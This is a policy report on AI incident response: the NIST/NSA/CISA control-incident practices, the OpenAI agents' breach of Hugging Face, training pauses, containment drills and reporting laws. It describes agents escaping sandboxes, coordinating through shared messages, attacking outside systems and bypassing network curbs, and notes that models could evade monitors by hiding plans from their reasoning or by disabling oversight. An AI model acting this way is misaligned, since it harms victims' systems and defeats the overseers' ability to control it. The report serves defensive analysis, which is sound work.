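An embedded evaluator works inside a developer for an extended period, with continuing access to its models and staff. This addresses the problem of audits going out of date within weeks and lets outsiders see models that the company uses internally. OpenAI has begun such assessments with four organisations and supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would embed outside evaluators in frontier developers. Anthropic and Microsoft have suggested similar arrangements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

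Miranda Bogen, director of the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil liberties group, doubts this will be enough. She argues that outside testers cannot change what companies do "without a complementary suite of tools". In a September paper, she and her co-authors also warn of capture, in which evaluators come to share the interests of the company they evaluate. People who see the same colleagues every day and need their cooperation are particularly at risk.

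Embedding therefore improves access but may reduce independence, and the contract will largely determine which effect is greater. The important terms are who can end the arrangement, whether the evaluators can publish a finding the company dislikes, and whether the company must delay a release while it fixes a serious problem. Under Anthropic's draft bill, evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the Department of Commerce within 72 hours, so the company at least could not keep the worst findings to itself.

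## Detecting and containing harm at the developer

When a model acts harmfully despite tests, restrictions and audits, its developer can often limit the damage faster than anyone else, because the developer runs the computers, issues the credentials and keeps the logs. It loses much of this advantage once the model's agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks, reach someone else's systems, and nearly all of it if the model's weights leave the company.

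On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents with little human supervision. The agencies are the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards; the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence service; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. "Super intelligence", or SI, means AI here. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* notes that a recent executive order directs federal agencies to use the new term in official communications.

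### Control incidents and near misses

The agencies define an "SI control incident" as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise an operator's policies, controls or security measures. These limits may be explicit or implicit, but they must define the task or keep humans in charge. An event can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company. An "SI control near-miss" is an event that stopped short of an incident, although the danger of one was imminent or reasonably foreseeable.

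An AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas an ordinary cybersecurity incident targets a system or its information. One event can be both, as when an AI agent breaks into another company's systems. But an agent that makes an unauthorised payment may cause a control incident without breaking into anything.

"Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. If an attacker hides a command in a web page and an agent obeys it, NIST, NSA and CISA treat the action as instructed. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the chief operating officer of the security firm Mitiga objects to excluding such cases. The distinction helps the developer find out why a model misbehaved but matters much less for containment, since the developer has to stop the agent and revoke its access either way.

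The word "significant" is also open to interpretation. The agencies recommend that each organisation set its own criteria and severity scores, and list severity scoring as an area for future work. Until a common scale exists, two developers could classify the same event differently.

### From the first alert to the restart

The ten practices follow the usual cycle of cybersecurity response. The last column sorts them by the timing rule.

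| Stage | Practice | Main steps | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | Limit agents' access, network connections and contact with one another; build ways to stop them | Mostly prevention |
| Prepare | 2. Staff readiness | Set severity criteria, run drills, open a channel for outside reports, work with outside auditors | Preparedness |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring | Watch the model, the software around it, the machines and the network | Prevention or mitigation |
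| Detect | 4. Protection of monitors | Test the monitors by attacking them; keep agents away from them and their logs | Prevention or mitigation |
| Respond | 5. Evidence | Keep weights, environments, logs and blocked actions | Preparedness |
| Respond | 6. Shutdown | Stop affected agents, pause similar ones, revoke credentials | Mitigation |
| Recover | 7. Restart | Rebuild, repair and check containment first | Mitigation |
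| Report | 8. Affected parties | Notify them and share timelines and transcripts | Preparedness |
| Report | 9. Government | Meet legal duties, then share further details voluntarily | Preparedness |
| Report | 10. The public | Publish details where appropriate, as early as feasible | Preparedness |

Only the first practice is mainly preventive, so the balance is nearly the reverse of that in California's SB 53. Counting individual recommendations would give a less lopsided result, because the first practice contains ten, eight of which aim to prevent an agent from doing harm.

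Detection starts with defining what each agent may do, since a monitor can't detect a breach of a boundary that nobody has set. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes using "canaries" to catch agents that have escaped. A canary might be a decoy password or file with no legitimate use, so it should produce few false alarms. The agencies also recommend treating a model's output as a possible attack on the monitor that reads it.

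The four monitored layers omit accounts and access tokens, which the Mitiga executive considers a serious gap because agents act through them. He sells security services to the companies he advises, but his point is sound. The receiving system's own log is independent evidence of what an agent did, and the agent usually can't alter it.

Responding quickly after detection matters more with AI agents than in most human attacks. Participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop on AI incidents warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The October practices therefore include automatically shutting down the affected agents' runs. Operators should also have shutdown policies for when a monitor fails or an agent tampers with it, because otherwise an agent could escape oversight by disabling its monitor.

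Automatic shutdown can be disruptive. If a developer runs 1,200 agents and its monitor raises a false alarm for each agent in 0.1% of hours, the developer would get 1.2 false alarms an hour. If each one paused every similar agent, the run would make little progress, and staff would be tempted to make the monitor less sensitive. Pausing one agent on a weak signal and the whole group on a strong one would reduce the disruption, but it would give a coordinated group more time to act.

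Stopping one machine may not stop an AI agent. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that workshop participants saw this as a particular difficulty because agents can use several tools and connected services. The developer has to revoke the credentials the agent obtained, rebuild the environments it compromised, and remove any hidden channels or code that would let it return.

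While containing the harm, the developer should preserve evidence, including model weights, intermediate versions and records of the actions that safeguards blocked. AI systems can behave differently under similar conditions, so investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident later. National Law Review advises companies to reconcile this record-keeping with their privacy and data-deletion rules before an incident occurs.

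Practice 7 sets several conditions for a restart:

- The developer rebuilds from versions of the weights, software and settings that it has verified.
- It patches or reports any flaws that the agent exploited.
- It checks that monitors, logs, network limits, permission limits and shutdown mechanisms all work.
- It confirms that the stronger controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did.
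- It documents the decision and the remaining risk, and prepares a report on the incident.

Recovery during training also requires that the repair not reinforce the bad behaviour or make it harder to detect next time. For example, if training penalises a model whenever a monitor flags its written reasoning, the model may learn to leave its plans out of that reasoning instead of abandoning them.

The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* says that organisations should start or resume work only if senior leadership is satisfied with the risk. One risk assessment may cover several training runs. This saves effort but is dangerous if a later run produces a much more capable model than staff had in mind.

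No agency enforces these practices. Lawyers writing in National Law Review expect them to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, which could give them some force in court. Such a benchmark would help only after someone had been harmed and sued.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face three months before the practices appeared, so OpenAI could not have followed them. Comparing OpenAI's response with the practices still shows which parts of it were slow. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the early events from OpenAI's presentation at the Black Hat security conference. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) gives most of the July dates, taken from OpenAI's technical report.

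| Date in 2026 | What happened | Comparison with the practices |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents begin leaving one another messages in a shared internal service | Practice 1 would limit such contact, and practice 3 would look for it |
| 26 May | Agents gain indirect access to the internet | This fits the definition of a control incident, although no outside victim is known at this point |
| 4 July | The agents' activity causes an outage; OpenAI revokes credentials, deletes the messages and patches a flaw | The repairs fit practice 6; practice 5 would preserve the messages first |
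| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | Containment and monitoring at OpenAI fail |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | The victim makes the first public report |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity | Practice 3, eight days after the attack began |
| 20 July | OpenAI attributes the attack to its own agents and informs Hugging Face | Practice 8, one day after detection |
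| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | Practice 10 |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish reports | Practice 10, with the outside scrutiny that practice 2 recommends |

Detection was the slowest part. OpenAI took 54 days from the agents' first indirect internet access to detect the activity that led it to Hugging Face, then two days to disclose its role. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the preceding weeks.

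In its technical report, OpenAI concluded that the safeguards used in its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. It had disabled certain safeguards in the test environment to measure the models' full capabilities. That is a good reason to switch off refusals but a much weaker reason to do without monitoring, because a monitor that stops an agent only when it leaves the practice targets need not lower the agent's score on the intended task.

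The 4 July outage was the best chance to contain the agents. A better response that day would have counted as mitigation, since the agents had already done harm inside OpenAI. OpenAI fixed the flaw it had found, but a week later the agents left their test environment through a separate flaw that nobody had known about.

This also shows a limit of the replay test in practice 7. Replaying the earlier activity could show that the patch worked, but not that the agents would not find another way out. OpenAI needed controls, such as a network gateway outside the agents' reach, that would hold even if the agents exploited another unknown flaw. NIST, NSA and CISA now advise developers to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses often.

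Deleting the messages may have made the investigation harder. If staff kept no copy, they lost evidence of which agents had cooperated and what later agents had learned from them. An experimental model that started training in June had access to messages earlier models had left, so resetting one agent would not have removed what the group had shared.

Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* cites METR's finding that roughly 1,200 supposedly separate agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Stopping only the first agent that set off an alarm would have left hundreds running, and the recommendation to pause similar agents matters most in cases like this.

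Hugging Face did most of the containment on its own side. Shivam's *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face* summarises the company's forensic account of about 17,600 actions over several days. If these were spread evenly over three days, the agents took about four actions a minute and would have taken roughly 240 more during a one-hour meeting to decide on a response. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents accessed was solutions to the cybersecurity test, stored in five datasets.

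OpenAI learned almost by accident that it was responsible. According to Willison, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials, and Hugging Face replied that it already had, because the attacker had used them. OpenAI also identified other organisations whose exposed credentials the agents had used. Under practice 8, developers should notify such organisations even if they were not the final target.

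Some other victims waited much longer. The Mitiga executive lists delays of 84 days before OpenAI notified Australia of a breach and about four months before Google confirmed that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. He puts typical log retention at 90 days, so if a developer is slow to detect a breach, the victim's logs can be deleted before the victim knows to save them. The Australian authorities would have had about six days to save their oldest relevant logs, and the three companies might have had none left from the time of the breach.

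### The pauses of August and September

OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped some of their work while they improved their controls. The August pauses mainly affected reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards the attempts that succeed.

| Company | Work affected | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for deployment | Two weeks; OpenAI announced it on 18 August |
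| OpenAI | Its largest planned frontier reinforcement-learning run | On hold until 28 August |
| Anthropic | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the training environments |
| OpenAI | Other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | From September, with no fixed end |

OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra*, and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026). The pauses were narrow, and both companies kept serving customers and continued other research.

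The September pause was much broader. OpenAI said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models (inference means running a trained model). The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reported that an agent had bypassed a network restriction during training on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI had already stopped that run. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer.

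The 20 September event happened about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run, so the earlier repairs had not closed every way out, although two weeks may have been too short to rebuild a large research network. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. It is unclear whether the September pause has fully ended. The condition for resuming is hard for outsiders to check because it depends on OpenAI's confidence rather than on a test an auditor could repeat.

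### Correcting a model already in use

A developer has to consider paying customers when it corrects a deployed model. It usually has four options, which differ in how much harmless use they interrupt.

| Correction | Cost to customers | What it may leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict a feature, such as the ability to run code | Work that depends on the feature stops, and other work continues | Users may get the same result another way |
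| Limit which users have access | Excluded users lose the service, including any whom the developer has misjudged | Abusers may return under other names |
| Roll back to an earlier version | Customers lose newer abilities and may have to retest their own software | The earlier version may have the same flaw |
| Withdraw the model | Every customer loses access | Harm already done, and copies outside the developer's control |

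The best choice depends on the cause. If a new email tool lets agents send messages that nobody approved, removing the tool is enough. If one group of users is running attacks, the developer can suspend those accounts. If a fault appeared with a recent update, the developer may be able to fix it by rolling back the update. Withdrawal makes sense when the fault affects most uses, or when the developer does not yet understand it and the possible harm is severe.

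A developer can quickly roll back to an earlier version of a model only if it has prepared to do so. It needs computing capacity to run the earlier version, and customers need to know how their software behaves with it. Suppose a hospital uses a model to sort incoming messages by urgency and has adjusted its instructions to the model to suit the latest version. A sudden rollback could put urgent messages in the wrong queue. Keeping the old version available for some months and encouraging customers to test against it would cost money but make an emergency rollback safer.

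A developer can also apply a correction to individual requests, as Anthropic does when it uses an older model to answer requests that Fable's classifiers flag. This works only if the classifier detects the problem, so it is poorly suited to faults that nobody has yet described.

Customers can revoke an agent's access to their email, files and payment systems without waiting for the developer. The agencies' advice on shutdown covers credentials "under the organization's control", which leaves customers responsible for the access they granted. If they do not know which agents hold which permissions, they may still be looking for access to revoke long after the developer has fixed the model.

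None of the four corrections works reliably on an open-weight model. The developer can remove the download page and publish a safer version, but withdrawing the model would take the cooperation of everyone who holds a copy. The same problem arises if a closed model's weights are stolen. Developers therefore have a reason to settle doubts about a model before releasing its weights, since they will have few ways to correct a mistake afterwards.

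### Signs that containment works

A company can write a shutdown plan without finding out whether its agents would stop. Homeland Security News Wire recommends a stand-down drill, in which an organisation tells its agents to stop and then checks that they can no longer access systems and have stopped all activity. The drill should include agents working together, and the check should rely on records from the systems the agents were using, because an agent's statement that it has stopped is very weak evidence.

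Drills can produce measurements that a written policy can't. The most useful measurement is the time between an agent's first forbidden action and its last, because it includes delays in both detection and shutdown. After the shutdown, staff can try the agents' old credentials to confirm that they no longer work on other systems. Staff can also stage escape attempts without warning the monitoring team and count how many it catches. They should also switch off a monitor on purpose to see whether the run stops, because if it continues unmonitored, the shutdown policy isn't working.

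A few successful drills do not prove much. Even 30 independent drills without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of 10%, by the 3/*n* rule used earlier for model tests. The developer would also need to repeat the drills after major changes to the model or its tools, because a more capable model may find a way out that its predecessor did not.

Restart records are also valuable evidence, because a record of who approved a restart, which checks had failed and what the company repaired is harder to produce for show than a general policy. If it shows that leadership delayed a restart because a check failed, outsiders have some reason to believe that the restart conditions affect decisions.

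Agents may behave better if they can tell they are in a drill, just as models may if they can tell they are being tested. Unannounced drills during ordinary training would reduce this problem. An outside auditor could choose the time and the agents, and collect the logs before the developer can edit them.

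## Reducing damage outside the developer

A hospital that can restore its records from backups recovers equally well whether the attacker used a closed model, an open-weight model or no AI at all. Such measures work even if the developer has lost control of its model or never had control of it. Thousands of organisations have to put them in place, and most of these have no dealings with AI companies.

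Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, call this work adaptation. They define it as reducing the expected harm from AI while taking as given which capabilities exist and how widely they have spread. Trained refusals and access limits, by contrast, are "capability-modifying" measures. Bernardi and colleagues expect these measures to become less effective as training gets cheaper and more developers can build dangerous models, but they want adaptation to complement them. There is a similar distinction in climate policy, where they cite an OECD estimate that 27% of finance goes to adaptation, but nobody appears to have made a comparable estimate for AI.

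### From harmful use to lasting damage

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into five steps. A developer builds a capability, the capability spreads, someone uses it harmfully, that use causes an initial harm, and the initial harm leads to wider damage. Adaptation acts on use, initial harm and wider damage. One of their examples is a small terrorist group that attacks critical infrastructure with the help of AI. Applied to a power grid, it looks like this:

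| Step | What happens | Type of intervention | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | The group mounts a cyberattack with AI | Avoid | Agreements between countries to trace and prosecute attackers; early detection of intruders |
| Initial harm | The attack takes the grid offline | Defend | AI tools that find and patch flaws; networks for sharing information about attacks |
| Wider damage | Hospitals lose power and businesses close | Remedy | Backup power, drills for restarting the grid, compensation |

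Under the timing rule, adaptation includes all three kinds of measure. Most avoidance is prevention, and remedies are mitigation, except for the drills, which are preparedness. Defence, like patching, can be prevention or mitigation. A budget for "adaptation" is therefore as hard to interpret as one for "resilience".

Bernardi and colleagues also propose a three-step cycle for choosing among these measures. In the first step, a power grid operator and the government, for example, would use model tests, data on how people use AI, and reports of past incidents to work out how an AI-assisted attack could reach the grid's control systems. Two US research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, acted on this sort of forecast when they invested in hardening infrastructure before AI tools for finding flaws had spread widely.

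The operator would compare possible responses, such as patching the control software or buying spare equipment, by their cost, their likely effect and how much they disrupt normal service. It would then put the best ones in place and measure the results, for example by timing a practice restart of part of the grid. If the restart took too long, the operator would repeat the cycle.

Bernardi and colleagues expect the most trouble at the last step. Countries took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were well understood, and they have less time to act on AI. Bernardi and colleagues don't claim that any particular measure in their examples is worth its cost, so their framework is more useful for listing options than for choosing between them. Choosing requires results, such as those from cyber defence.

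### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with 11 partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation (Anthropic, 2026). The partners got access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries in June, including some in power, water and healthcare. Under the timing rule, most of this work is prevention, although partners have also used the model to respond to ongoing attacks.

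Anthropic also scans open-source software itself. After the model reports a possible flaw, Anthropic or an outside security firm reproduces it, reassesses its severity, checks whether a fix already exists and writes a report for the maintainers, who are often volunteers. The maintainers then write a patch, and everyone who uses the software has to install it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave these figures in May for flaws of high or critical severity:

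| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Rated serious by the model | 6,202 |
| Of those, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Real flaws | 1,587 |
| Real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers (some without a check, at their request) | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Maintainers had patched only 14% of the serious flaws reported to them. Anthropic said many reports were recent and its count probably missed some patches, but it acknowledged that maintainers were overloaded. Some had asked it to slow down.

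The numbers have since grown. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reported in October that partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Including those from Anthropic's own scans, more than 33,000 flaws were serious. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) reported over 9,300 patches, or about 7% of all the flaws found, and noted that the partner data came from only 33 organisations.

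The sharpest criticism comes from Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells data on software vulnerabilities. His *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 open-source findings in Anthropic's records by 2 November, with only 217 marked as fixed. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 of those findings and 15 of those fixes since early September. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities and had confirmed six, all of low severity.

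The 217 fixes probably make the programme look worse than it is. Most of the 37,966 findings had not become public, and maintainers can't fix a flaw that nobody has reported to them. Anthropic's records have also been inconsistent. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found 421 patches on the company's dashboard and 202 in its detailed list. By the end of November, *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported 629 confirmed patches among 5,087 flaws in Anthropic's disclosure programme. That is 12%, far better than 217 out of 37,966 but still low seven months after the launch.

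Garrity's point about severity is better supported. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious, while the maintainers rated 51.3% as serious. Anyone who planned repairs from Claude's ratings alone would assign scarce staff to many minor problems.

He also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, which he takes as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. It could equally mean that defenders fixed the flaws in time, or that attackers had plenty of easier targets. Outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right, partly because Anthropic withholds details of unpatched flaws to avoid helping attackers. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, calls this lack of detail "a big problem".

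Organisations that maintain their own code can patch flaws much faster. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, patched over 2,100 flaws in the three weeks after its launch. Another way around the bottleneck is to expose less code, which protects against flaws that nobody has found yet. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes how the maintainers of OpenSSH, a common remote-access tool, reduced the amount of code reachable without logging in by about 20%.

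### Faster repairs in the UK

The UK government's *Government cuts cyber-attack fix times by 84% and launches new profession*, published in February 2026, describes a service that scans 6,000 public bodies for around 1,000 types of vulnerability, tells the responsible organisation how to fix each one, and tracks the repair until it is complete. The median repair time for one group of vulnerabilities fell from 50 days to eight.

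That group consists of flaws in the domain name system, which directs people to the right website. For other flaws, the median fell from 53 days to 32, a cut of 40%. Both figures count from when the organisation receives the alert, so they exclude the time that a flaw went unnoticed. The government did not compare the scanned bodies with similar ones outside the service, so some of the improvement may have other causes.

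The result is still encouraging, especially because the government credits automated scanning and clear instructions and does not mention AI. Much of the delay apparently came from people not knowing about a flaw or what to do about it. But the service has not solved the wider problem, and The Record notes that the government had already abandoned its pledge to protect all its organisations against known cyber threats by 2030 because it was unrealistic.

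### A window of four months

Suppose open-weight models gain a new ability to find and exploit software flaws 120 days after a closed model does, which is near the short end of recent lag estimates. Vetted defenders get the closed model on the first day. A large company scans its own software, while a small hospital has to wait for its supplier.

| Step | Large company | Small hospital |
|---|---|---|
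| Find the flaw | 14 days (invented) | 60 days (invented) |
| Confirm and report it | 7 days (invented) | 30 days (invented) |
| Write a patch | 14 days | 14 days |
| Test and install the patch | 43 days | 90 days (invented) |
| Total | 78 days | 194 days |

Anthropic reports that writing a patch took an average of 14 days for serious flaws that Mythos Preview found. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) cites Verizon data showing that companies took a median of 43 days to patch critical flaws last year, up from 32 days in 2024.

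In this example, the company finishes 42 days before the capability becomes widely available, and the hospital finishes 74 days after. The hospital would still finish too late if the flaw were found instantly, because the remaining steps take 134 days. It would also finish too late if it installed the patch in 32 days, the UK median for flaws outside the domain name system, because the total would still be 136 days. Doing both would cut the total to 76 days, and the hospital would finish in time.

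Publishing a patch creates another deadline besides the four-month window, because attackers can study the patch to find the flaw it fixes. A researcher at the security firm Dream told Axios that one attacker had built a working exploit nine hours after a critical flaw was disclosed. The hospital's supplier publishes its patch on day 104, so the hospital spends the next 90 days exposed to anyone who can do this, whether or not they have a new model. Finding flaws faster makes this period start earlier but doesn't shorten it.

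Anthropic plans to shorten the disclosure period for serious flaws to 30 days in January 2027, compared with the industry's usual 90. This puts pressure on slow suppliers, but a hospital that needs 90 days to install a patch gains nothing from a faster supplier. Measures that don't depend on any single patch, such as multi-factor authentication and separate networks for medical equipment, would protect it better. Backups and paper procedures would limit the damage if those measures failed.

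### Synthetic DNA and public health

Biology has a similar checkpoint outside the developer. A company that makes synthetic DNA can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences, have staff review close matches, and check who the customer is. An attacker who got his instructions from an AI model still needs the material, so screening can stop him whichever model he used. Screening fails if he can find a supplier that doesn't screen. AI design tools may also produce sequences that work like a listed one without closely resembling it, so suppliers need to keep updating their software.

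Legal requirements to screen synthetic DNA are patchy. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) reports that Australia did not require suppliers to screen it before sale. Yet the paper's source, the 2021 Global Health Security Index, ranked Australia second in the world in the category covering risky research and responsible science, with a score of only 50%. Evidence that screening works is even harder to find than laws requiring it. A supplier can count the orders it refused, but many of those may have come from legitimate researchers with poor paperwork.

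If screening fails, the damage depends on how quickly doctors notice an outbreak and whether they can treat the patients. Australia got full marks for real-time surveillance and reporting but looked weaker on treatment. It had 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, compared with an OECD average of 4.6, and scored 61.1% for its health supply chain, which includes stockpiles. In a small survey in Queensland, only two of six hospitals had trained for a chemical or biological emergency in the past year. Money spent on these gaps would also help in a natural epidemic, so it is less likely to be wasted if no attack comes.

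### Measuring readiness

Gandhi and colleagues chose these figures as part of a method for measuring how ready a country is for harm from AI. They sort indicators into three groups. Vulnerability covers background conditions, such as how much a country relies on digital services. Coping capacity covers the country's ability to respond immediately after a shock, including its emergency services and how quickly organisations install patches. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term policies, such as security standards and DNA screening.

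The Australian trial shows why the choice of indicator matters. An international index placed the country in its top tier for cybersecurity, yet only 15% of government bodies met the required security practices in 2024. A minister who saw only the index would probably direct new funding elsewhere. Both measures can be right if the country has good policies that its own agencies don't follow.

Other indicators were weak substitutes for what Gandhi and colleagues wanted to measure. They used the number of software developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, as a stand-in for the number of cybersecurity professionals, and their results include no figure for patch installation. They had no baseline for adequate resilience and did not attempt an overall score. The UK's scanning service could provide data on patching, since it records how long thousands of public bodies take to repair real flaws.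 A similar measure for backups would be the time a hospital needs to restore its records in an unannounced test.

*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* adapts the method to companies that deploy AI agents. A company increases vulnerability when essential services come to depend on its product, and it increases coping capacity when it gives customers tools to detect and recover from failures. The trial assessment used Microsoft's public documents, which are better evidence of what the company offers than of whether its customers could recover from a failure.

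### Do defenders gain as much as attackers?

Attackers and defenders can use the same models, but defenders often have source code that attackers lack, and they may get a restricted model first. Bernardi and colleagues argue that this head start could shift the balance towards defence if frontier models find and fix flaws faster than widely available models can exploit them. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with an earlier Claude model two Firefox versions before.

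But AI that speeds up finding flaws equally for both sides can help attackers more, because defenders must still write and install patches. Suppose that AI cuts the time to find a flaw from 60 days to six, and the time to build an exploit from ten days to one (all four figures are invented). The attacker's total falls from 70 days to seven. The defender still needs 14 days to write a patch and 43 to install it, so the defender's total falls only from 117 days to 63. A head start of 120 days more than makes up the difference, but only for defenders who have access to the model and the staff to act on what it finds.

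The claim therefore holds best for organisations like Mozilla, which control their own code and can send updates directly to users. It is weakest for small organisations that depend on suppliers, and for old equipment whose manufacturer no longer issues patches. Axios also reported that, over the next two to three years, attackers are expected to start automating before defenders see the benefits. Anthropic hopes defenders will eventually gain a permanent advantage, which could happen if developers use AI to catch most flaws before they ship their software.

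In biology the delays are longer and harder to remove. AI may help scientists design a vaccine in days, but they still have to test it, factories have to produce it, and health workers have to give it to millions of people, while the infection can keep spreading.

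## Reporting incidents and near misses

Developers and victims usually learn of an AI incident first, so everyone else depends on them for a warning. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI did not notify the Australian government until September. Legal reporting duties are supposed to shorten such delays. How well they work depends mostly on which events they cover and when the deadline starts.

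### What a reporting system must settle

Reporting rules must specify which events count, who reports them, to whom and how fast, what the recipient may do, and who may read the report. The definition of a reportable event matters most, because nobody has to report an event that falls outside it. A broad definition catches more early warnings but may produce more reports than a small office can read. When a developer's own agent misbehaves, the developer has the logs, but the victim often knows more about the damage. Keeping reports secret encourages candour, but it also prevents other developers who may be making the same mistake from learning from them.

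The right reporting rules depend on whether the report is for emergency response or for learning. Suppose an agent is using a hospital's stolen passwords. The hospital needs to know within hours which passwords to change, and it can act on the warning even if the developer does not know why the agent misbehaved. An investigator who wants to prevent a repeat needs the logs, the cause and an account of which safeguards failed, and the developer may need weeks to assemble them. The developer's staff also have to admit their mistakes, which they are unlikely to do fully if a prosecutor can use the report against them.

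One deadline can't serve both purposes well, so some laws require reports in stages. Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* describes one such law, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. Since 11 September 2026, it has required manufacturers of digital products to send an early warning of a severe incident within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month after that.

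The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier AI developers, warned against deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis. Its slides for a May workshop appear in NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The Forum's members would have to meet those deadlines, so they have an interest in longer ones. Staged reports resolve most of this concern because an early warning needs very little analysis.

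### Duties in California, New York and the EU

The table compares the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), New York's RAISE Act, the EU AI Act and the Code of Practice that accompanies it. New York's definitions come from the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) and its deadlines from the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026). The Code's deadlines come from the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), where GPAI stands for general-purpose AI. For the AI Act, the table takes the definition of a serious incident from Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) and the list of enforcement powers from the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

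| Rule | Events that trigger a report | Deadline | Recipient | Recipient's powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force | Death or bodily injury from theft of or tampering with model weights, or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to defeat controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, the police or another suitable authority | Must review developers' reports; may pass them to the legislature, governor, federal government or state agencies |
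| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that an incident has occurred; 24 hours for the same imminent risks | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; for the 24-hour notice, as in California | Must review developers' reports; may pass them to other government bodies |
| EU AI Act, in force | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Without undue delay | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Since August 2026 the Commission may request information, seek access to a model or order a recall |
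| Code of Practice, voluntary | The same, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | As under the AI Act | As under the AI Act |

The two state laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The reporting trigger for deception excludes tests that the developer designed to elicit it.

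The definitions of a reportable incident differ more than the deadlines. If a thief copies a model's weights and nobody has yet come to harm, neither state requires a report. The Code requires its signatories to report the theft within five days, because stealing the weights is a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code. The Code's rule is better, since the authorities would want to know before the thief uses the model.

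The first version of New York's RAISE Act, which Counsel Stack reproduces, had a broader definition. It also covered a model acting on its own without a user's request and the critical failure of a developer's controls, if such events gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the narrower version in March 2026. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), that version aligned some key definitions with California's.

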